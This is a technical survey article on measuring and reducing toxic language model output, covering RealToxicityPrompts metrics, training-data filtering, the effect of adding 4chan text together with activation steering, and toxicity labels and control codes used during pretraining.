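# Data filtering, attribute control and decoding constraints against toxic language model output, and their limits when the prompt is already toxic

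## Toxic continuations and how they are measured

A language model is a computer program that, given the start of a text, produces words that could plausibly come next. It learns from enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web. People on the web insult and threaten each other, so models learn to produce insults and threats as well. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, called this "toxic degeneration" and showed that it can happen after an opening that contains nothing offensive. Toxic output is a problem for any product that shows people model text, from email autocomplete to chatbots. Most attempts to prevent it change either the text a model learns from or the way it picks the next word. They generally help, but less so when the opening is already toxic.

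### From a context to a continuation

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research rests, has about 50,000 of them. The text that a model has before it at a given moment is its context, or prompt. From the context the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A higher logit means a likelier next token, but logits can be any size, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

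probability of token i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

Suppose the context is "The driver leaned out of the window and called him a", and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "liar" with a logit of 2, "idiot" with 1 and "cab" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The program draws one token at random with those probabilities. Many researchers remove the unlikely tokens first. In nucleus sampling, the usual method, the program keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, often 90%. Here "liar" and "idiot" total 91%, so "cab" is dropped and the probability of "idiot" rises to 27%.

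The drawn token joins the context and the computation starts again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to a clean continuation on one run and an abusive one on the next, so researchers sample many continuations for each prompt. The model's own output can also make the context toxic, and an insult drawn early in a sentence affects every logit after it.

Training determines the logits. The training program feeds the model the first part of a human-written passage and checks the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.4 if the model gave the right token 67%, and about 2.4 if it gave it 9%. The program adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the penalty, and repeats this over billions of tokens. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the token was polite or true. The model reduces it by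 making good use of the context, including its topic, style and mood. If a forum post has been abusive for three sentences, the fourth is presumably more likely to be abusive than a random sentence from the web, so a model that predicts politeness there gets a larger penalty than one that matches the hostile context.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its model Gopher, says that language models are "trained to reproduce their input distribution, not to engage in conversation." When researchers gave Gopher the question "What am I thinking?", one continuation was a diary-like passage about lying awake at 12:37 am, and another was a string of further questions. Researchers call a model trained only in this way a base model. Today's assistants also go through post-training, which pushes them towards helpful and inoffensive replies, but GPT-2 and the 2020 version of GPT-3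 did not.

### What counts as toxic

Nobody can read millions of continuations by hand, so researchers judge them with a classifier, nearly always Perspective API. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built it to help websites moderate comments. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave ..."

The score runs from 0 to 1 and represents the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic. About eight readers in ten should find a comment with a score of 0.8 toxic. The score does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a much nastier remark in careful wording. Gehman and colleagues set the threshold for toxicity at 0.5, and most later researchers kept it there. The classifier makes errors, notably on text by and about minorities. It will go out of service on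 December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### RealToxicityPrompts

The standard test set is RealToxicityPrompts, introduced in the 2020 paper of the same name. Gehman and colleagues built it from the OpenWebText Corpus, about 8 million English documents that Reddit users had linked to. They cut the documents into sentences, kept those between 64 and 1,024 characters long, and scored each one with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so a random sample would have contained few of them. They therefore took 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on), 100,000 in all. They split each sentence in the middle, used the first half as the prompt and the second as the human continuation, and scored each half separately. After further cleaning, the set contained 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic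 ones, with an average length of just under 12 tokens.

Only about 22% of the prompts are toxic, even though half of the original sentences came from the two upper bands, because the toxicity of a sentence usually sits in one half of it. The scores of prompts and human continuations even have a slight negative correlation (r = −0.08). This doesn't show that people follow abuse with politeness, because the selection of sentences produces some of the pattern. If a sentence from the top band has a clean first half, the toxicity must be in the second half.

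*GLaM* (2021), Google's report on a model of that name, compares human and model continuations of 10,000 prompts. As the prompts became more toxic, the human continuations became slightly less toxic, while the model's continuations became more toxic, closely tracking the toxicity of the prompt.

To test a model, Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. They scored the continuations without the prompt, so an offensive prompt does not count against the model by itself. Two numbers summarise the result:

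- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both are worst-case measures. For toxicity probability, a prompt with one toxic continuation in 25 counts exactly as much as a prompt with 25.

In 2020 the researchers got the following figures for five base models with no remedy applied. CTRL takes a label for the kind of text to generate, and in the last row the label specifies Wikipedia text.

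| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia label | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

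GPT-3 had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 in this test, but their figures are practically the same. Without a prompt, CTRL with the Wikipedia label (last row) was clearly less toxic than the other models. Most of that advantage disappeared when the models were given a prompt from the test set.

These scores come from the 2020 version of Perspective, which Jigsaw has since retrained. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the whole test set in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The score for the prompt "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" went from 0.84 in the published set to 0.11. When they rescored the old continuations but kept the old split between toxic and non-toxic prompts, the models looked less toxic than before.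 When they rescored the prompts as well, the figures went up again, most of all for toxic prompts, presumably because the prompts that still counted as toxic were the worse ones. A figure of 0.88 from 2020 and a lower figure from 2023 may therefore differ only because the classifier changed, so a comparison between two remedies is safe only if the same version scored both.

### What "at least once in 25" means

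A toxicity probability of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of continuations are toxic. Suppose that every prompt has the same chance q of a toxic continuation on each draw. The chance of 25 clean draws in a row is (1 − q)^25, so

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − q)^25

For GPT-2 on toxic prompts, 0.88 gives q = 1 − 0.12^(1/25), or about 8%, so on this assumption about 92% of single continuations would be scored non-toxic. On non-toxic prompts, 0.48 gives about 2.6%. Although 0.88 is less than twice 0.48, the corresponding q is more than three times as large. Near the top of the metric's range, large differences in q produce only small differences in the metric, which matters when judging a remedy that lowers it from, say, 0.88 to 0.81.

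Real prompts have different rates, so the true average is higher than the equal-rate figure. The curve of 1 − (1 − q)^25 climbs steeply and then flattens, so raising an already high rate adds little to the toxicity probability but a lot to the average. At the other extreme, if 48% of the prompts yielded toxic text every time and the rest never did, the toxicity probability would still be 0.48, but 48% of individual continuations would be toxic.

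In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) ran the small GPT-2 with the same sampling settings but drew only one continuation per prompt. About 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. This is above the 2.6% floor, as expected, and much closer to it than to 48%. The figure comes from part of the test set and a later version of Perspective, so it confirms little more than the order of magnitude.

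The equal-rate assumption does hold when GPT-2 runs without a prompt, because every draw then has the same context, a marker for the start of a text. Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.33 in this setting, which corresponds to about 1.6% of single outputs. The rate after a toxic prompt is 8% or more, and the difference gives a first idea of how much the context contributes.

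Toxicity probability also depends on how many continuations are sampled per prompt. If each continuation has an 8% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability is about 0.88 over 25 continuations but only about 0.57 over 10. HELM, a widely used public benchmark of language models, samples five per prompt, and its main measure is what Pozzobon and colleagues call the toxic fraction, the share of individual continuations that are toxic. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a successor with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, samples ten. Its prompts are also much longer, at about 400 tokens on average, and its continuations run to as many as 512 tokens, which leaves more room for toxic text to appear. Figures from these benchmarks should therefore not be compared directly with those from 2020.

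The same caution applies to measurements of newer base models, though their direction is clear enough. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) report toxicity probabilities of 98% to 99.5% on toxic prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and 20% to 22% on non-toxic prompts. Their prompts come from DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark whose toxic prompts were chosen to draw out toxic text. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a study of newer reasoning models, uses 1,200 toxic prompts from the same benchmark and identifies them as a subset of RealToxicityPrompts. Zhang and colleagues also describe their toxicity probability as an average score, which cannot be right because an average of 0.98 would exceed the expected maximum of 0.84 that they report for the same model. It is probably a share of prompts. Even so, these figures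 show no sign that newer base models have become better at resisting a toxic prompt.

### Three families of remedy

*Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, sorts the general-purpose remedies into three families. Data filtering removes toxic text from the training material, or trains a finished model further on clean text. Attribute control conditions generation on a stated property such as "non-toxic", through a label in the input or a classifier that steers the model as it runs. Decoding constraints leave the model unchanged and alter the step from logits to token. In the example of the driver, a hard constraint would forbid "idiot", leaving "liar" with 88% and "cab" with 12%. A soft constraint might subtract 2 from the logit of "idiot", cutting its probability from 24% to about 4%. Filtering and attribute control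 are meant to make the model itself give "idiot" a lower logit.

Liu and colleagues claim that all of these methods have "limited performance when the context has already been poisoned." They call a context poisoned if it already includes content at odds with human values, whether a malicious user put it there or the model produced it earlier. This definition is broader than toxicity, since it would include a politely worded suggestion to cheat a friend. They also tested the claim on collections of moral situations rather than on toxicity scores, so applying it to toxic language requires separate evidence.

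"Poisoning" has an older meaning in computer security, where it usually refers to data poisoning. An attacker adds crafted examples to the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The damage is in the model's parameters and affects everyone who uses it. A toxic context doesn't change the parameters, and its effect ends when the context does. The terms "toxic prompt" and "toxic context" avoid confusion with data poisoning.

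## Removing toxic text from the training data

Filtering acts earliest of the three remedies. The training penalty pushes a model to predict whatever its training text contains, so a developer who doesn't want it to predict insults can remove them from the text first. A program scores every training document for toxicity. The developer chooses a threshold, deletes every document that scores above it, and trains a new model from scratch on the rest, using the same training procedure as before.

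The main difficulty is choosing the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps a document that scores 0.4, even though about four in ten readers would be expected to object to it. A lower threshold removes that document, but ordinary web text mostly has low scores, so a filter set at 0.1 or 0.05 also deletes much writing that hardly anyone would mind.

### Word lists, classifiers and single tokens

Checking a document for words from a list is the scoring method that needs the least computation. C4, a large collection of English web pages, was filtered with a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) points out that such a list also removes harmless uses of the same words. For example, a list containing "idiot" would remove a page on car repair that mentions the "idiot light", an old name for a dashboard warning lamp. Word lists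 also miss contempt expressed without any of the listed words.

A classifier such as Perspective API takes the surrounding words into account, which helps with both errors, but running one over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of computing time. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reduced that time by combining a word list with a classifier. They were removing text about biological threats, but the same design would work for abuse. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in without further checks. A small classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled documents, then examined the rest. The researchers estimate that the classifier used 0.83% of the computation that went into training the language model, so the computation required is not much of an argument against filtering.

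Both methods keep or drop whole documents, so they may drop a long, useful page because of one abusive comment. They can also leave in enough unwanted text for a model to learn from it. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, yet it picked up some basic French from short French passages inside them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this example to argue for filtering individual tokens. Their classifier labels each token as wanted or unwanted, and they test two ways of handling the unwanted ones. In loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

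Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the neighbouring field of biology. They also calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the computation the filtered model had used with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering.

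They did not try the method on toxic language, where the choice between loss masking and removal might matter a good deal. Take the sentence "The driver called him an idiot and drove off." With loss masking, the model is not trained to predict "idiot" but is trained to predict "and drove off" after it. In principle, this teaches the model to continue from an insult without adding another, which removal does not do.

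### Further training on clean text

Training from scratch is expensive, and many people who use a model did not make it, but they can continue training the finished model on clean text. Researchers call this domain-adaptive pretraining, or DAPT. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan et al., 2020) introduced the name and used the method to adapt general models to particular subjects. Gehman et al. applied it to toxicity in the same year by treating non-toxic web text as the subject and adapting GPT-2 to it.

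DAPT continues training the existing model on clean text, using the same penalty as before. Clean text rarely contains insults, so training lowers their probability wherever the model makes it noticeable. This takes far fewer steps than training a new model, but it starts from a model that has already learned from the abusive text. Clean documents also contain few abusive passages, so DAPT offers little direct training on what should follow one. Any improvement after a toxic prompt has to carry over from clean contexts.

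### What DeepMind's filters cost

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on all of C4, then trained copies on versions of C4 filtered by Perspective API toxicity score. A threshold of 0.2 kept 311 million documents (85% of C4), 0.1 kept 209 million (57%), and 0.05 kept 78 million (22%). All the models had the same design and trained for 300,000 steps, so the differences between them come from the text, not the amount of training.

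C4 already contained little toxic text, partly because it had been filtered with a word list. Only 0.6% of its documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, the usual threshold for calling text toxic, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training text. The strictest filter deleted 78% of the collection, or about 130 documents for every one above that threshold. Even the mildest filter deleted about 25 for every one.

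Filtering reduced the probability of toxic output without a prompt from 0.16 for the unfiltered model to 0.04 for the most strictly filtered one, but much more toxicity remained when the prompts were toxic. To check whether filtering made the models worse at predicting text, the researchers measured their loss, the average penalty per token, on documents kept out of training. The last row of the table shows a smaller, unfiltered model.

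| Model | Share of C4 kept | Loss on cleanest documents (score below 0.1) | Loss on toxic documents (0.5 or more) | Loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, no filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 1.4 billion, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
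| 417 million, no filter | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

The loss is a negative logarithm, so it can be converted into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token. On the cleanest documents, the strictest filter raised the loss by 7%, which lowered that probability from 10.0% to 8.5%. On toxic documents, it raised the loss by 34%, which lowered the probability from 7.3% to 3.0%.

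Welbl and colleagues report that the strictest filter left the large model with roughly the same loss as the 417-million-parameter one. This is fair as an average, but the comparison depends on how toxic the text is. On the cleanest documents the filtered model was still slightly better than the small one (2.47 against 2.55), while on toxic documents it was far worse (3.52 against 2.91). A higher loss on toxic text is partly what the filter is for, but the higher loss on clean text and on Wikipedia is an unwanted side effect. So is the drop in accuracy from 50.1% to 34.9% on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Human raters noticed much less damage, and found the filtered models' continuations about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as before, with differences of at most 4%.

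The threshold of 0.2 looks like a better tradeoff. This filter removed 15% of the documents and achieved 60% of the strictest filter's effect on toxic text, while adding only 0.03 to the loss on the cleanest documents. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 makes continuations of toxic prompts cleaner, but the main drawback is lower general quality.

Filtering had two other drawbacks that aren't shown in the table. The filtered models got worse at predicting text about minority groups and text in their dialects, and they became less useful for recognising abuse. Welbl and colleagues trained a small toxicity detector on the models' internal activity. Its F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.78 with the unfiltered model to 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one. This drop is modest, but the main objection to filtering starts from it.

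### The case for leaving toxic text in

A model trained on little abusive text may be worse at recognising abuse, which may make later attempts to steer it away from abuse less effective. According to a later study of the same problem, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that filtering out toxic text reduced a model's ability to identify toxicity and lowered its scores on most kinds of question answering.

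*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claims that toxic training text can make the final model less toxic. It builds on a 2024 analysis by Lee, Bai and colleagues, who found that a model still contained the components that produce toxic output after preference training and had only learned to bypass them. Li and colleagues reasoned that if these components remain anyway, it might be better to make them easy to find.

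Their argument concerns the geometry of a model's internal activity. While a model processes a token, each of its parts produces a list of numbers, called an activation. A list of 1,000 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. If a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and some will overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

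entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

Here v_i and v_j are unit vectors in the directions of the two concepts. The value is 0 if concept i is at right angles to every other concept, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with informal speech, pushing an activation 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from informal speech, and the model starts to sound stiff. With an overlap of 0.1, the same push moves the activation only 1 unit away from informal speech.

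Li and colleagues suspected that concepts that are rare in the training data become more entangled because the model fits them in among the common ones. They first tested this in a toy model that had to represent twelve short repeating sequences in only four dimensions. When four of the sequences were rare in the training data, they were more entangled than the other eight. As the researchers added examples of the rare sequences, their entanglement fell towards the average of the others, about 0.8.

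They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model of about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 the same and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so the total grew from 20 to 26 billion tokens. They trained each version twice. To see how clearly the models represented toxicity, they fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to the activations of each attention head, one of the 384 small units that carry information between tokens in this model. The probes were slightly more accurate on the 25% version than on the C4-only version, and more of them had very high accuracy.

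Activation steering, also called inference-time intervention, targets those heads. The researchers picked 30 heads and, at each step of generation, shifted their activations along the direction from toxic to harmless text. The model's parameters do not change, and the operator can set the strength of the shift. The next table compares the C4-only model with the version trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and ToxiGen is a set of texts about 13 demographic groups. The table uses loss on ordinary web text as a proxy for general quality.

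| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
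| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With steering it is less toxic at every strength, but the same strength affects the two models' loss differently, so it is fairer to compare rows with a similar loss. Weak steering brings the 4chan model to 20.09 on RealToxicityPrompts with a loss of 2.65, while the C4 model needs medium steering and a loss of 2.72 to reach about the same level. At higher loss the 4chan model's advantage on this test disappears. It scores 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and the C4 model scores 13.33 at 2.88. On ToxiGen the steered 4chan model remains far less toxic throughout. However, the probes that measured the heads were also trained on ToxiGen, and if they supplied the steering directions too, steering should look best on that test.

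Li and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), a common post-training method in which the model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the better one. After DPO, the C4 model scored 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts and the 10% model 13.02, with nearly equal losses of 2.71 and 2.73. The DPO result is probably the best evidence in the paper, because it involves no probes and developers use the method. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, gave a much smaller difference, 28.00 against 25.78.

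The evidence that the 4chan model resists attacks better is less convincing. Automatically generated attack prompts produced harmful output in 46% of attempts on the strongly steered C4 model and 38.5% on the strongly steered 4chan model. With 200 attempts per model, chance alone could produce such a gap. Steering also left the 4chan model with a much higher loss, 3.23 against 2.88.

Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. In Olmo, which has one billion parameters, they measured how well probes could pick out toxicity, which is related but is only weak evidence about its overlap with other concepts. The toy model also exaggerates how much concepts must overlap. With N concepts in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least the square root of (N − M) / ((N − 1)M). For twelve concepts in four dimensions, that minimum is 0.43. For the 1,024 dimensions that Li and colleagues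 give for Olmo's activations, it never exceeds about 0.03, however many concepts there are. Training may still produce larger overlaps than necessary, as it did in the toy model, but lack of room doesn't force them in a model of Olmo's size, and larger models have even more room. The benefit of toxic text could therefore well shrink as models grow, though nobody has measured whether it does.

Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to a collection that its makers had already cleaned, so the experiment also did not test the choice a developer faces, between a web collection and a filtered version of it. 4chan posts have a distinctive style, which may be easier for a model to isolate than the scattered rudeness of the general web. The researchers also chose 10% using the same toxicity scores they then report for it, which tends to make the result look better than it is. They call 25% an exaggerated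 share and advise others to find the right amount by experiment.

Their results on general ability give little support to either side. The average score on eight standard tests was 51% or 52% at every share of 4chan text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing yields 25%, scores ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%.

### Rewriting harmful text, and when to start

Developers can also keep the subject matter and change how the training text treats it. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to keep the useful facts and explain what was dangerous or wrong. They turned the worst pages into short dialogues in which somebody makes a harmful request and gets a reasoned refusal. They also marked harmful passages with a special tag.

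Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, asked at what point the rewritten material should enter training. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as Li and colleagues used. Each model was trained on only safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of its training, and on the rewritten material as well for the rest. The 100% model is equivalent to strict filtering, since its training data did not cover harmful subjects in any form.

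When the researchers tested the models straight after this training, with ordinary sampling, the 100% model was the least safe of the four, and the models that had switched at 20% or 60% were the safest. Sam and colleagues also used the tags during generation, by discarding any draft that the model seemed about to tag as harmful. This worked best with a different schedule, in which the model was trained on the tags from the beginning, presumably because it had more training in connecting them with harmful text.

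This result, based on far more training data, supports Li and colleagues on one point: a model trained on nothing harmful is not automatically the safest. It does not show that abuse should stay in the training data as it is. None of the four schedules left the harmful text in unaltered, so the experiment compares leaving harm out with explaining it. Sam and colleagues measured how often a model complies with harmful requests, which is different from how often it is rude. The models that started earlier were also trained on more of the synthetic material, which makes it harder to separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. The researchers reply that quantity cannot be the whole explanation, because more of the material did not consistently make a model safer.

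### Why filtering works better on knowledge than on toxicity

Compared with these mixed results, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* was a clear success. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biological threats. The filtered models did poorly on questions about that field and showed no loss of ability elsewhere. When the researchers then trained them on the missing subject, the filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

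O'Brien and colleagues found no such durability for toxic and generally harmful text. The variants they examined of the filtered model from *Safety Pretraining* were not consistently harder to corrupt by further training than unfiltered models, and prompts that contained several examples of bad behaviour also worked on them. The researchers speculate that the explanation is the difference between knowledge and propensities. A laboratory technique consists of precise facts found in a small part of the training data, and a model that never read that part cannot reconstruct them, whereas a propensity such as rudeness requires no precise facts. Their own experiments on toxicity were limited to models that another team had made.

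Rathi and Radford offer a similar explanation for an unexpected result. After removing medical tokens from the training data, they trained their models to refuse medical questions. Li and colleagues' argument implies that this should have been difficult, since the models had seen so little about medicine. Instead, the models trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A drug name is unfamiliar to a model trained without medical text, but an insult is not unfamiliar to a model trained on clean text, because it consists of ordinary words that appear often in other contexts.

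The same reasoning suggests why no filter can remove a model's ability to insult. "You", "are", "a", "stupid" and "pig" all occur in harmless documents, and so does the grammar that joins them. A filter can make the combination rare, which lowers its probability in an ordinary context, but a hostile context can raise it again. O'Brien and colleagues found that even models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous knowledge could use that knowledge when it was in the prompt. Someone has to find information about biological threats before putting it in a prompt, whereas a single rude sentence gives the model most of what it needs to produce abuse.

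### Whether filtering pays at scale

All of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, and there is some evidence that the drawbacks of filtering change with model size. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared raw text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of various sizes on each version for as long as training helped, with many passes over the same text.

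The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss. Larger models even benefited when the researchers added documents with their words in random order. Bad text seems to interfere with learning in small models, while large ones can still learn a little from it.

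The main experiment used only 670 million tokens, and the results for the full archive are extrapolated. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, not filtering might become the best policy at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. By the usual formula, training a model with a trillion parameters on that collection once would take about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, roughly 700 times fewer. Below the estimated threshold, filtering for quality still saves computation.

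Their filters also removed text that was repetitive, badly written or in another language, and they judged the models mainly by loss, along with some common tests of general ability. Neither loss nor these tests measure whether a model trained on unfiltered text insults people more, though the findings of Welbl and colleagues suggest that it would. The results weaken the assumption that the text a toxicity filter deletes is worthless and can be removed without making the model worse. For a large model that has already used most of the available text, the deleted pages probably had some value, so the developer has to justify the filter by the behaviour it prevents.

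### What developers report

Filtering is common, but public descriptions of it give little detail. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta among others. According to Sam and colleagues, the usual filters are simple rules that block certain web addresses or explicit profanity and remove only a small amount of harmful text. If so, common practice is closer to C4's word list than to filtering at a threshold of 0.05.

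In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several leading developers had said about filtering harmful content. None of the developers had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a current assistant's behaviour comes from its filtered training data and how much from post-training. The best public measurements of how a toxicity filter affects a model still come from research models with one or two billion parameters.

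## Steering generation with labels and classifiers

A developer can label toxic text in the training data instead of deleting it. If abusive pages begin with one label and clean pages with another, the model can learn how they differ, and a user can request clean text by putting its label before the prompt. In a second form of attribute control, which works on a trained model, a classifier scores the possible next tokens and the program adjusts their probabilities based on those scores.

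### Control codes

CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters from the software company Salesforce, is an early example of the first form. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, gathered 140 GB of text from Wikipedia, news sites, Amazon reviews, 45 Reddit forums and other places. They cut it into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put a control code, a special token naming the source, at the start of each one. The model then learns the probability of a text x given a code c:

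P(x | c) = product over all positions i of P(token i | earlier tokens, c)

The model is trained with the same penalty as any other language model, except that the code is in the context at every step. It can therefore lower its penalty by learning which words go with which code. When Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL the prompt "My neighbor is" with the code for a relationships forum, it continued with "a jerk and I don't know what to do". With the code for a legal forum, it continued with "threatening to sue me for not letting him use my pool".

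These codes stand for sources and subjects. There is no code for politeness, but a user can ask for Wikipedia's style, which is mostly polite.

### Tags for toxicity

Gehman and colleagues tried such a code in 2020 and called the method attribute conditioning, or ATCON. They took about 150,000 random documents from the OpenWebText Corpus, put a toxic or non-toxic tag in front of each, and trained GPT-2 on them for three passes. When generating, they put the non-toxic tag before every prompt. The toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.44, and without a prompt it fell from 0.33 to 0.26. Fluency also fell only slightly, with perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) rising from 18.04 to 18.91.

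One likely reason for the weak effect is that the model gains very little by learning the tag. Only 2.1% of the documents in that corpus have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. If the researchers used that threshold, about 98 documents in 100 had the same tag. On average, a tag cannot reduce the penalty for a whole document by more than the tag's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is:

entropy = −(0.021 × ln 0.021 + 0.979 × ln 0.979) ≈ 0.10

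A single token adds about 2.9 nats to the loss, and a document has hundreds of tokens, so training does little to make the model use the tag. Two equally common tags would raise the limit on how much the tag can reduce the loss to 0.69 nats per document. Tagging each sentence separately would raise it further, to as much as 0.69 nats per sentence.

### Labels from the start of training

ATCON added its tags to a model that had already finished training. At NVIDIA, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, trained new models with the labels already in the data. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens, scored each one with Perspective API, and tried two kinds of label:

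- MEDA (metadata augmentation) puts "toxicity: 0.5" before samples that score 0.5 or more, and "toxicity: 0.1" before samples that score below 0.1.
- INST (instruction augmentation) uses a sentence instead, such as "This is a non-toxic post."

Samples with scores between 0.1 and 0.5 got no label. The researchers also left out some of the other labels at random so that the models would work without labels. With INST, about 65% of all samples had no label.

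The table gives toxicity probabilities over all of RealToxicityPrompts, with toxic and non-toxic prompts combined. All the models trained on 150 million samples. In the filtered models' training data, a cleaner sample replaced each one that scored 0.5 or more.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Filtered data | INST, no label before the prompt | INST, non-toxic label before the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
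| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Training with labels does little to reduce toxicity unless the label is also supplied at generation. With the label, the models were clearly less toxic than the filtered ones, although the filter removed only 4% of the samples. Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.35 reduced the smallest model's toxicity to 0.23. The researchers did not go as low as Welbl and colleagues, who used thresholds of 0.1 and 0.05, because they would have had trouble finding enough clean text to replace what they removed.

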